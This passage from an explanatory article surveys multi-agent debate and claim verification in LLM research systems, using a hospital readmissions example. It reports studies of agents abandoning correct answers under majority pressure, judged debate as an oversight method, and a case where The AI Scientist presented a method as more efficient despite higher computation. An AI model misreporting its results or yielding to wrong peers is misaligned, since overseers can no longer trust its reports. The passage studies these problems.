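| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |

LASE solved only about four more problems than the vote did, but it used about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2% on the same problems, so LASE's only benefit with that model was using fewer tokens.

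LASE works only as well as the model's confidence predicts its errors. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when the model's least certain token had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 50%. Confidence is therefore a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and LASE would probably accept those without discussion. An overclaim is likely to be this kind of error, because a missing qualifier gives the writer no reason for doubt. The proof that LASE improves accuracy also assumes that seeing a correct peer's response helps the leader on average.

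### Following the majority

Real agents often don't benefit from debate, because they give in to a wrong majority. In *The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of ten identical agents. Over three rounds, the agents either debated or corrected their own answers without seeing anyone else's, and then voted. The tasks were school mathematics problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

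| Task and model | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens used by debate, relative to self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4× |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 2.2× |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 3.3× |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 2.8× |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 2.2× |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7× |

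(The paper gives the range of the last column as 2.1 to 3.4. The values here come from its token counts.)

Debate performed worse in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Most of the extra tokens came from each agent reading nine other agents' answers in every round.

In a third condition, agents received other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better with this irrelevant reasoning (63.2%) than with its peers' reasoning about the same problem (58.8%). Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the irrelevant reasoning may have contained useful hints about arithmetic. Still, the result weakens the case that agents learn from each other's arguments.

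The study also measured the equivalents of the repair rate r and the spoil rate c in the earlier model of a chain of agents. During debate on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9% of their right ones. If those rates stayed constant, the share of wrong answers would settle at 6.9 ÷ (6.9 + 18.8), or about 27%. For Ministral, the rates were 10.7% and 70.0%, which would lead to about 87% wrong. Qwen's agents gained from debate on balance, but the team did better still when they worked alone. Debate greatly reduced Ministral's accuracy on this task.

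On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call sycophancy. This figure doesn't measure how often agents were wrong to follow the majority, because the most common answer is often correct. A more telling result is that on 32.3% of GSM-Hard problems, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer but the vote chose another. The same measure is less informative for multiple-choice questions, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time.

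The models in this study were small, and each agent saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the useful part. Larger models may do better, but Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a 2025 study by Wynn and colleagues that found accuracy could fall during debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In that study, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones under pressure from their peers.

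Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured this pressure using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements, debating one character at a time. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%.

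These reversals were rare, but in the study's statistical analysis they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Their rarity is discouraging for the hospital example, where the one agent that kept the qualifier would have to overturn a wrong majority.

### Positions that barely move

Agents can also debate at length without changing anything. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (September 2026), Qian tested recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, with instructions at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

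Instructing the agents to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how often they reported strong agreement, but had little effect on their final choices. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19% under hostile ones. Across the committees, 92.2 to 96.6% of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

The questions asked for opinions and had no correct answers, so the study doesn't test whether debate improves an answer. An agent that keeps a reasonable opinion hasn't made a mistake, and agents that choose the same option at the start have little reason to switch. But the study does show that a transcript full of objections is weak evidence that the agents scrutinized a claim. If a research system's log shows one agent attacking the claim about readmissions and another defending it, a developer still has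 to check whether the claim changed and whether it should have.

These agents kept their answers, while those in the May study often followed the majority. The studies used different models, team sizes and kinds of question, so it's hard to tell which of these matters. Du and colleagues saw both behaviours in a single model. Agents quickly changed their answers on facts that the model was unsure about, but were very hard to persuade when every copy had started with the same answer. A debate between copies of one model may therefore settle doubtful details without correcting the errors that the model makes consistently.

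### Mixing different models

Using different models is an obvious way to avoid shared errors. In an early trial by Du and colleagues, Google's Bard solved 11 of 20 mathematics problems alone and ChatGPT solved 14. When the two debated each other, they solved 17. On one problem, both began with wrong answers, and ChatGPT used part of Bard's reasoning to reach the right one. Twenty problems are too few to establish much, and the trial did not compare the pair with two copies of ChatGPT.

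The puzzle study provides more evidence. The table shows the share of puzzles that the teams solved completely before and after debate, with each character decided by majority vote.

| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before debate | After debate | Average agent before debate | Average agent after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
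| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues' finding that average accuracy stays flat. One likely reason is that most of the teams in this study mixed strong and weak models. Before debate, the vote did worse than the average agent, as can happen when two weak agents outvote a strong one that is right. Debate gave the strong agent a chance to explain its answer. But the agents also reconsidered the puzzle one character at a time, and the study had no control group of agents that did so alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking.

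A mixed team may also do well because it has a strong member rather than because its models differ. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve. If so, a developer who knows which model is strongest might do as well using it alone. A team of three different strong models did modestly better than three copies of GPT-5 nano, but the mixed team also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, so its members may simply have been better at the puzzles. Disagreement at the start did seem to help, since teams ended up more accurate, other things being equal, on puzzles where they had begun without a clear majority.

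A simpler option is to give copies of one model different roles. In Choi and colleagues' test, debate between agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% when the same agents voted. On mathematics, with roles such as lawyer and economist, voting scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. Roles may change what an agent pays attention to, but they can't give it knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

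Differences in what the agents have read may matter more for a research system. If one agent has the full evaluation and another has a newspaper report about extra night nurses, each can give the other new information. The experiments described so far in this section did not test this possibility, because they gave every agent the same question and no documents of its own.

### Arguing before a judge

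*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue about an answer in front of a person who decides between them. Debate is meant to help people oversee AI, because a judge who couldn't have worked out or checked the answer alone may still be able to tell which side is right about one specific point. The debaters don't have to agree, so the pressure to conform matters less.

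Later researchers tried this with language models on both sides. The title of a 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues gives its main finding, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Wu and colleagues cite the same paper for its warning that language models used as judges can favour an argument because of its length or position.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared judged debate with asking the judge directly. According to Qian's summary of their results, debate helped on questions about an article that only the debaters could read. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same access to information. More turns of debate brought no significant benefit.

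The hospital example suggests why access matters. Suppose the judge hasn't read the forty-page evaluation. One debater claims the programme works and quotes the sentence about a 12% fall. The other quotes "did not fall in the other three". A program can confirm that both quotations are in the document, and the judge can then see that the first debater left something out. The opponent has done the searching, so the judge only has to compare two short passages. A judge who had the whole evaluation could have found the second passage without help. If there were no document to quote from, the judge would have to decide which debater sounded more convincing.

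An orchestrator that receives only summaries is in much the same position as that judge, so judged debate resembles research systems more closely than most of the tasks used to test peer debate do. SmoothScore's skeptic agent, which searches cited documents for evidence against a conclusion, already does part of the opponent's job. Neither agent can use a document it never sees.

### Arguments too long to refute

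A quotation settles a dispute quickly because the judge can check it in one step, but some claims rest on long arguments. Suppose a debater claims that the programme would save money and supports this with a 100-step calculation in which one step is wrong. The opponent has good reason to doubt the total but can't find the mistake. If the judge has time to check only one step and the opponent picks it at random, the chance of finding the error is 1%.

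No simple rule for the judge solves this. If an opponent loses whenever it can't point to the mistake, a dishonest debater can win by making its argument long enough to hide the mistake. But if the opponent can win just by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere, it can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate, which moves the debate to that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole calculation then has only a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance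 of being right, so the estimator can express serious doubt about the total without knowing where the mistake is.

The same arithmetic shows how much small errors in the estimates can matter. If the estimator had said 99.9% for each step, the calculation would have had a 90% chance of being right, and hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9% by inspecting a single step. The proof therefore assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than its opponent. This is a mathematical result about an idealised debate, so it doesn't show how well language models would perform in either role.

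### Debate over long texts

Debate has been studied much less on long texts than on short answers. Choi and colleagues ran a small test in which agents debated summaries of news articles. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference summary. The best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after three rounds of debate scored 0.283. On a second measure, based on longer matching sequences, debate scored slightly lower than the single agent (0.185 against 0.187).

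Differences this small suggest that debate changed the wording very little, but they can't show whether it made the summaries more faithful. "Readmissions fell by 12% in two of five hospitals" and "readmissions fell by 12% in all five hospitals" share most of their words, so this kind of score would barely distinguish them.

Another approach, used by the 2025 system MAD-Fact, is to split a long answer into claims and have several agents debate whether each one is true. This turns a long text into short questions that the agents can vote on. Like other methods that check claims one at a time, it can't detect omissions.

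Debating whole reports would require a lot of reading. If five agents each write a report of 10,000 tokens and each agent reads all five in every round, the team reads 250,000 tokens per round before revising anything. With ten agents it would read a million, because the reading grows with the square of the number of agents. Every revision would also risk the kind of damage that Chen and colleagues measured.

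The experiments above don't show whether debate reduces the number of unsupported claims in a long report with citations. To find out, researchers would have to compare debate with two alternatives, agents revising alone and agents voting on individual claims, using the same documents and token budget for each. They would also have to count omissions, since agents may settle a dispute by deleting the disputed sentence.

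## Checking claims against sources, and where in the process to do it

Agents in a debate often have only one another's answers to work from, whereas a verifier, an agent or program that checks claims against evidence, goes back to the documents. It could open the hospital evaluation and find in the table of results that readmissions didn't fall at three of the five hospitals. Whether it does depends on how it picks out the claim, which documents it may consult, and whether earlier agents recorded the source.

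### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a draft report describes the readmissions programme and then states, "It cut readmissions by 12% in all five hospitals." A typical verifier handles the sentence in six steps:

1. It extracts the claims.
2. It restores their context, so that "it" becomes "the discharge programme".
3. It applies a rule about permitted evidence, such as the cited document only, everything the subagents gathered, or the whole web.
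4. It retrieves the relevant passages, here the table of results.
5. It gives a verdict, usually that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
6. It repairs the claim, deletes it or sends it back to the agent that wrote it.

The first two steps can be more elaborate. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a small model also restores times, causes and comparisons that a sentence leaves out, then revises each claim until someone could check it objectively. A mistake in these steps changes the claim that the verifier checks.

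What a verifier's verdict means depends on which sources it may use. If it may use only the cited document, it checks whether that document supports the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues for searching the wider literature, because a citation check skips claims without citations and can't tell whether the cited source is outdated or cherry-picked. But a wider search can also lead the verifier to a press release that repeats the claim's error.

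Retrieval can fail because a page is missing or behind a paywall. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial research systems, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues couldn't extract the text of about 15% of cited web addresses for these reasons.

The verifier in *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system, checks whether the evidence supports an answer and rules out plausible alternatives. For example, a passage showing that Ronald Reagan was once president isn't enough to establish who was president on the date of a signing. When a check fails, the verifier explains what is missing, and the researching agent gets a limited number of further attempts.

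Repairs can introduce new errors. *Vestrum* (2026) reports development tests on 120 questions in which an auditing agent checked every final answer against the original records. The agent rewrote 82 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A more selective auditor changed only 12, repairing 6 and breaking 4. These numbers are small and the tests didn't involve long reports, but the results are consistent with the damage that Chen and colleagues found when systems revised whole reports.

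### How splitting a sentence can hide an overclaim

Splitting text into small claims became standard with FActScore (Min et al., 2023). It divides a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compares them with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts the source supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) instead runs a series of Google searches for each fact and judges it from the search snippets.

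SAFE also addresses a weakness of FActScore, that a text can score well by stating very little. It sets a target number of facts, K, and measures

precision = supported facts ÷ all facts

recall = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If K is 200, a report with 190 supported and 10 unsupported claims scores 95% on precision, recall and the combined score. If the writer keeps only the 20 safest claims, precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 10% and the combined score to 18%. Omissions still barely show up, as with the hallucination rate.

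Splitting a sentence into very small claims can also remove the words that make the sentence false. The table splits the sentence about all five hospitals into three facts.

| Claim | What the evaluation contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The programme ran in five hospitals | A list of the five hospitals | Supported |
| The programme cut readmissions | Falls at two hospitals | Supported |
| The reduction was 12% | Falls of 12% at two hospitals | Supported |
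| Whole sentence: it cut readmissions by 12% in all five hospitals | No fall at three hospitals | Contradicted |

The false sentence gets a perfect score after splitting, because no piece contains the link between the 12% and all five hospitals.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets out criteria that help explain the failure. The three pieces satisfy entailment, which requires extracted claims to be true whenever the original text is true, but not coverage, which requires them to capture everything checkable in the original. A developer who tests only for entailment would therefore miss the problem.

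Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that splitting sentences into claims has no natural end. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can yield a claim about each state, and eventually the claim that California exists. They note that earlier studies don't consistently find that finer splitting improves fact-checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that a claim keeps its truth value when a system splits it.

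Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, propose keeping each fact together with its qualifiers. In the hospital case, the core would be "the programme cut readmissions by 12%" and the qualifier "in all five hospitals". The verifier checks the two together but can mark the qualifier alone as wrong, which identifies exactly what a repairing agent should change. If only the qualifier is wrong, the sentence scores one out of two, which is too high for a manager whose decision depends on the qualifier.

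TriQua's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores on 157 biographies. A method that splits facts into bare subject–relation–object triples did about as well with four of the five models tested. This is weak evidence that qualifiers don't matter, because the human scores also counted atomic facts, so a qualifier lost in splitting could be missing from both sets of scores.

### Experts, agents and a benchmark with changing labels

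Researchers usually test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. Huang and colleagues also tested the experts. They asked PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory to write research questions about their own specialities. Three deep research systems answered the questions, and the students judged 40 claims per report, selected for importance and risk. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the items. Most were real sentences altered to contain an error, such as a reversed cause or a dropped qualifier.

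The experts, working alone, judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained an introduced error. The experts must therefore have accepted many false claims, although they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

Huang and colleagues therefore let the benchmark's labels change. When a verifier's verdict contradicts a label, an expert compares the evidence the verifier submits with the label's existing justification and accepts whichever is stronger. The researchers score the verifier only after this decision. Over three such rounds, with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

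The experts didn't simply defer to the agents. The published percentages for one round of auditing correspond to these counts:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Test claims | Expert right after auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The last row matters most for research systems. When the expert and the agent made the same mistake, they didn't disagree, so nothing prompted a closer look and all 16 errors remained.

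Agents could also take the expert's role. In every pairing that Huang and colleagues tested, an agent that chose between its own verdict and another agent's labeled more accurately than the other agent alone.

They also built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches the web and summarises each document it finds. It then runs follow-up queries on each document to recover details the summary omitted. This makes it slower than SAFE but better suited to finding details deep in a long document, such as a figure in a table. The benchmark's test portion has 621 claims from 15 reports, and the verifiers below all ran on GPT-4.1.

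| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

(Precision here is the share of approved claims that are supported according to the labels. Recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier approved.)

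DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than GPT Researcher, a research agent the team adapted to check claims. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims, probably because search snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical statement. GPT Researcher approved nearly every claim.

The lead may be somewhat inflated, because DeepFact-Eval proposed the label changes in two of the three rounds. Experts decided whether to accept each change, but any wrong change they accepted would raise its score. The team also tested it on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, where a review of the disagreements between verifier and label raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Reviewing only disagreements can't lower the score, because it leaves out cases where the verifier and the label agree but are both wrong.

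### What a judge's mistakes do to a hallucination rate

The hallucination rate each verifier would have reported for the same 621 claims can be calculated from its precision and recall. The benchmark's labels mark about 41% of the claims as unsupported, including the introduced errors.

| Judge | Hallucination rate it would report |
|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 13% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 39% |
| Benchmark labels | 41% |
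| SAFE | 69% |

Changing the judge can therefore change the rate from 13% to 69% for the same reports. DeepFact-Eval's rate is close to the rate from the labels, even though it misjudges one claim in six, because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then

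measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Consider a 200-claim report with 10 unsupported claims, and a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 8 unsupported claims and 19 supported ones, so it reports a rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. If s and f are known, the formula can be turned around:

h = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

This gives 5% again, but only if f is accurate. If the researchers thought f was 12% instead of 10%, they would calculate a true rate of about 2%. Low hallucination rates are especially hard to measure because a small error in estimating the false alarm rate can change the result by more than half.

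This applies to every hallucination rate that a model judge has produced, including those of Zhan, Fan and Jang and their colleagues. Comparing systems scored by the same judge is safer than relying on a single rate, but only if s and f are similar for each system. They might differ if one system cites long technical papers and another cites news stories, because the papers could be harder for the judge to check.

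Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a model judge for about 80,000 checks of whether a source supports a statement. On a sample of 100, its verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62, and they caution against treating the verdicts as ground truth. By their measure, 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support in the sources it listed. Zhan and colleagues put Perplexity's fabricated and misattributed claims together at 22%. Someone who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the product from someone who saw only the second, though the two studies used different questions and definitions.

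### Planted errors in a chain of four agents

An error may also become harder to catch as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this with a chain of four agents that answers questions about company filings. A researcher, the only agent that sees the filing, extracts figures from it. An analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency.

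Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher agent's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to "supply chain disruptions", and the reviewer approves the text because it is consistent.

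In the first experiment, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but 50.9% in the final text. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones caught 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final text. In the final text, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both checks.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain makes errors harder to detect. That is plausible, because an 8.3% increase appears in no filing, so a checker would have to redo the calculation. But they calculate the detection rate out of all 346 errors at every stage. Some of the false numbers had probably dropped out of the text by the end, which would explain part of the fall in detection.

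A second experiment tested other models on the researcher's output, again without the filings. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models were better at catching false percentages than false dollar amounts, since a company's costs could easily be 13% higher than they are. If a subagent wrote "15% fewer readmissions" instead of 12%, the number would also look plausible, so only checking it against the evaluation could expose it.

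The third experiment compared three arrangements, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as all four agents.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality rating out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

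The checks at handoffs, which Singh and Pawar call gates, made a large difference. Each gate is a program that compares the numbers with the known correct answers and attaches a correction for the next agent.

They argue that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the final check could only flag errors, and no agent corrected them afterward. The final check's 2.3-point advantage over no check is therefore probably variation between runs. A fairer comparison would send the flagged report back to the writer for correction.

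The quality ratings of the unchecked chain and the chain with a final check differ by 0.28, even though the two worked identically until the text was complete. The lower rating for handoff checks may therefore also be partly noise. Some of the drop is probably real, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the false number disappeared but the correct one never replaced it.

### What 10.6%, 16.2% and 23.1% count

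Singh and Pawar calculate an escape probability for each gate, which is the share of the 346 errors that the gate didn't detect. The three values are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives the chance that an error passes all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the gates couldn't match because of rounding or formatting, but the two percentages also measure different things.

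| Figure | Number of errors | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | about 37 | Errors that would pass all three gates if each gate missed errors independently |
| 23.1% | 80 | Errors that no gate detected |
| 16.2% | 56 | Planted numbers still in the final report |

The gates tended to miss the same errors. The first gate missed 85, and the later gates caught only about 5 of those, when independent gates would have caught about 48. Whatever made the first gate miss a number, such as an unusual format, probably made the later gates miss it too. Shared errors also limit voting between copies of one model.

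At least 24 of the 80 undetected errors disappeared because the agents left out the affected numbers for reasons unrelated to the gates.

Singh and Pawar's own figures for how many planted errors remained in the text suggest that they misread the 89.3% when they take it to mean that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff.

| Output of | No check | Check at every handoff |
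|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer (final report) | 60.7% | 16.2% |

With checks at handoffs, only 24.6% of all errors were still in the writer's text when the last gate examined it, and that gate detected 10.7% of all errors. If it detected only errors that were present, it caught about 43% of those remaining, compared with about 78% and 74% for the first two gates on the same basis.

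The table also casts doubt on the advice to focus mainly on the first gate. That gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst must often have ignored the correction. The number of errors fell more after the second gate. Running the system with one gate at a time would show how much each contributes.

The main obstacle to applying these results to research reports is the type of error. A gate that compares only numbers would approve "The programme cut readmissions by 12%" if 12% is the right number, even if the source doesn't support the rest of the claim. The gates also had the correct answers, whereas a research system has to find the right passage first and may misread it. Singh and Pawar say they didn't test changes below 5% or systems with parallel branches. In a branching system, a second subagent might expose the error by finding the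 correct figure, or reinforce it by reading the same false source. They also didn't test handoffs that carry citations or structured fields, which might prevent the information from being lost.

### Keeping the link from claim to source

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a report can score well overall even when its individual citations can't be verified. A system can make checking easier by storing the link between a claim and its evidence when an agent first makes the claim. A log of searches isn't enough, because it might show that a subagent opened the hospital evaluation but not which table the 12% came from.

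Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call the goal claim-level auditability. They propose a graph that links each claim to specific evidence and labels the link, for example as support or contradiction. They suggest four measures for such records. In the hospital case, provenance coverage would measure whether the readmissions claim has a link, and provenance soundness would measure whether the linked passage supports it. Contradiction transparency would measure whether the report shows the three hospitals that didn't improve. Audit effort is the work a reader has to do to trace the claim.

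An evidence ledger is a simpler record, with one entry per claim. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a version in which an agent reads a claim and its evidence, chooses one of four relations, and decides whether the author should look again. An entry for the overclaim might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The programme cut readmissions by 12% |
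| Evidence | Table of results: 12% falls at two hospitals, no fall at three |
| Relation | Mixed evidence |
| Action | Return to the author |

On 2,335 claims from three existing collections, the agent chose the right relation 67.6% of the time. It sent back to the author 88.5% of the claims that had a problem, but also 32.8% of those that were fine. It was weakest on mixed evidence, the relation in the example, identifying only 44 of 192 such claims. It may still have sent back some of the other 148 under a different label.

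In that test, 61% of the claims had a problem. A real report would have far fewer problems, so most warnings would be false alarms. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 71 claims in a 200-claim report with 10 unsupported claims would go back to the author, and only 9 of those would need attention. An author who finds that seven out of eight warnings are false may stop reading them. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary reports, where many claims are simpler.

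### When the evidence, the verifier or the inference is at fault

Even a perfect record of which source supports each claim can't correct an error in the source. If an evaluation reports 12% when the true figure is 8%, the ledger will correctly show that the evaluation supports the claim of 12%. A verifier that looks for independent sources may find only the same false source again, as could happen to the checking agent that Zhu and colleagues tested.

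A verifier that works from the same evidence as the writer can make the same mistakes. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its new method improved accuracy but used more computation, and the paper still presented the method as more efficient. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a reviewing agent can miss such an error because it checks whether the text matches the results, not whether the results meet the original goal. The hospital system would need to give its verifier the manager's original question. Otherwise, if the manager asked about small hospitals, the verifier might approve an answer about large ones because its findings were accurate.

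Some conclusions can only be supported by combining passages. Checking "Only the hospitals that hired extra night nurses improved" would require the evaluation for data on readmissions and the local newspaper for the hiring. A verifier that looks at one passage at a time would reject the sentence even if it is true, so the system has to keep both passages and the reasoning that connects them. Calculations are easier to check because a program can repeat them. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims this way. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

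Conversely, a reader can draw a false conclusion from text in which every sentence has support. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a logic-based check can approve such text, because the false part is what a reader would naturally infer. An example is "At two hospitals, readmissions fell by 12% after the programme began". To catch the problem, a verifier has to work out what the manager would believe after reading the sentence, then look for evidence against that belief, as an opponent in a judged debate would.

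### The cost and coverage of each position

Checking a claim when one agent hands it to another can catch an error before other agents build on it, and the agent that read the source may still have it open. But many findings never reach the report, so some of this checking is wasted. Checking the finished report covers exactly what the reader will see, including any overclaim the writer added, but the checker has to find the evidence again unless the system kept a record.

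Suppose the subagents' findings contain 600 claims and the final report contains 200. The table uses the costs Huang and colleagues measured for DeepFact-Eval.

| What the verifier checks | Ten claims at a time | One claim at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Findings at handoffs (600 claims) | $126 | $696 |
| Final report (200 claims) | $42 | $232 |
| Both | $168 | $928 |

Few developers would pay $928 to check one report. A cheaper plan is to run simple programs at every handoff, for example to confirm that a quotation exists or that a number matches its source, and to use the expensive verifier only on conclusions that would affect a decision. Checking ten main conclusions one at a time would cost about $12. This plan would still miss an overclaim in a minor section, and it depends on the system correctly identifying which conclusions matter.

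*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a system whose verifier reviews the research plan, then requires every cited web address to match a page the system retrieved, and finally compares the report with the findings. The address check takes little computation and should eliminate invented links, but only a verifier that reads the page can catch a misattribution.

The last check should also come after the last edit. An agent that shortens the report after verification can remove "in two of five hospitals" from a sentence that the ledger still lists as supported.
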